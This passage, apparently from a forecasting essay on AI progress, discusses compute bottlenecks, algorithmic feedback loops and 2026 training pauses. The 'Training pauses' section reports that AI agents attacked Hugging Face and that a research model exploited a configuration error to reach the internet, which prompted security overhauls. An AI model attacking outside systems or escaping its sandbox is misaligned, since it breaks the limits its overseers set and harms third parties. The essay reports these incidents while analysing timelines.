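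Compute is a second obstacle to the optimistic account, since experiments need chips. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers this one of the strongest objections to the idea that software progress could accelerate without more hardware, but he concludes there is a good chance that compute would not be a bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* takes the opposite view and gives much more weight to shortages of experimental compute and real-world data. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute limits research, so the model can't settle the dispute.

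The strength of the feedback between better AI and faster research can be estimated from figures in the same paper. In the version of the model that includes researchers, 1% more research labour eventually improves algorithms by about 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64%. Suppose AI does the research, the number of chips is fixed, and a 10% improvement in algorithms gives the developer 10% more useful labour. The extra labour leads to a further improvement of 6.4%, then 4.1%, then 2.6%, and so on:

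10% ÷ (1 − 0.64) ≈ 28%.

At the estimated value of 0.64, feedback almost triples the original improvement, but each round adds less than the one before, so the total levels off. If the value were above 1, each round would add more than the last, and growth would speed up even without new chips. The estimate is for one company with human researchers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for AI systems that work much faster and cost much less.

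AI is doing more of the work at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That rate can't last, since it would mean a roughly 4,000-fold increase in a year. The amount of use also doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries.

Reed argues mainly that a data shortage would slow a sudden acceleration. Even if he is right, progress could continue at today's pace and still fall several years behind *AI 2027*. Forecasting a slowdown from today's pace requires another reason, such as weaker returns to RL or less compute.

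Forecasters disagree about whether scaling will stall. Toby Ord, who estimated that each further gain from RL needs far more compute, expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* extrapolates from AI's economic impact so far and estimates that AI will be able to do all remote work in about a decade, though a slowdown is likely to make that longer. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that compute, data, investment and energy can all keep growing at their present rates until 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

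### Training pauses

Developers also slowed down on purpose several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI said that it had paused for two weeks the RL training of models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This followed an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. In a post that month, OpenAI wrote that stricter security in its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

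In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of agents searched for ways out of the company's restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the restart covered reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models.

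Anthropic's delay could be easier to confuse with a shortage of text, because it affects pretraining. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's parameters, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January (UNN, *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to help build the next one.

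If horizons double every four months, a developer that pauses for six weeks ends up about 20% below where it would have been. Measured over a six-month period that includes the pause, its doubling time would be about 5.2 months instead of four. A pause like this in 2027 would look much like the start of a data stall.

The difference between a pause and a data stall should become clear after training resumes. A pause delays later models by a fixed amount of time but doesn't change how fast they improve, while a data stall would make each increase in pretraining compute improve models less. A data stall would also affect developers that had not paused. Outsiders will have trouble telling the two apart, because the leading developers don't publish how much compute or text they used to train their best models.
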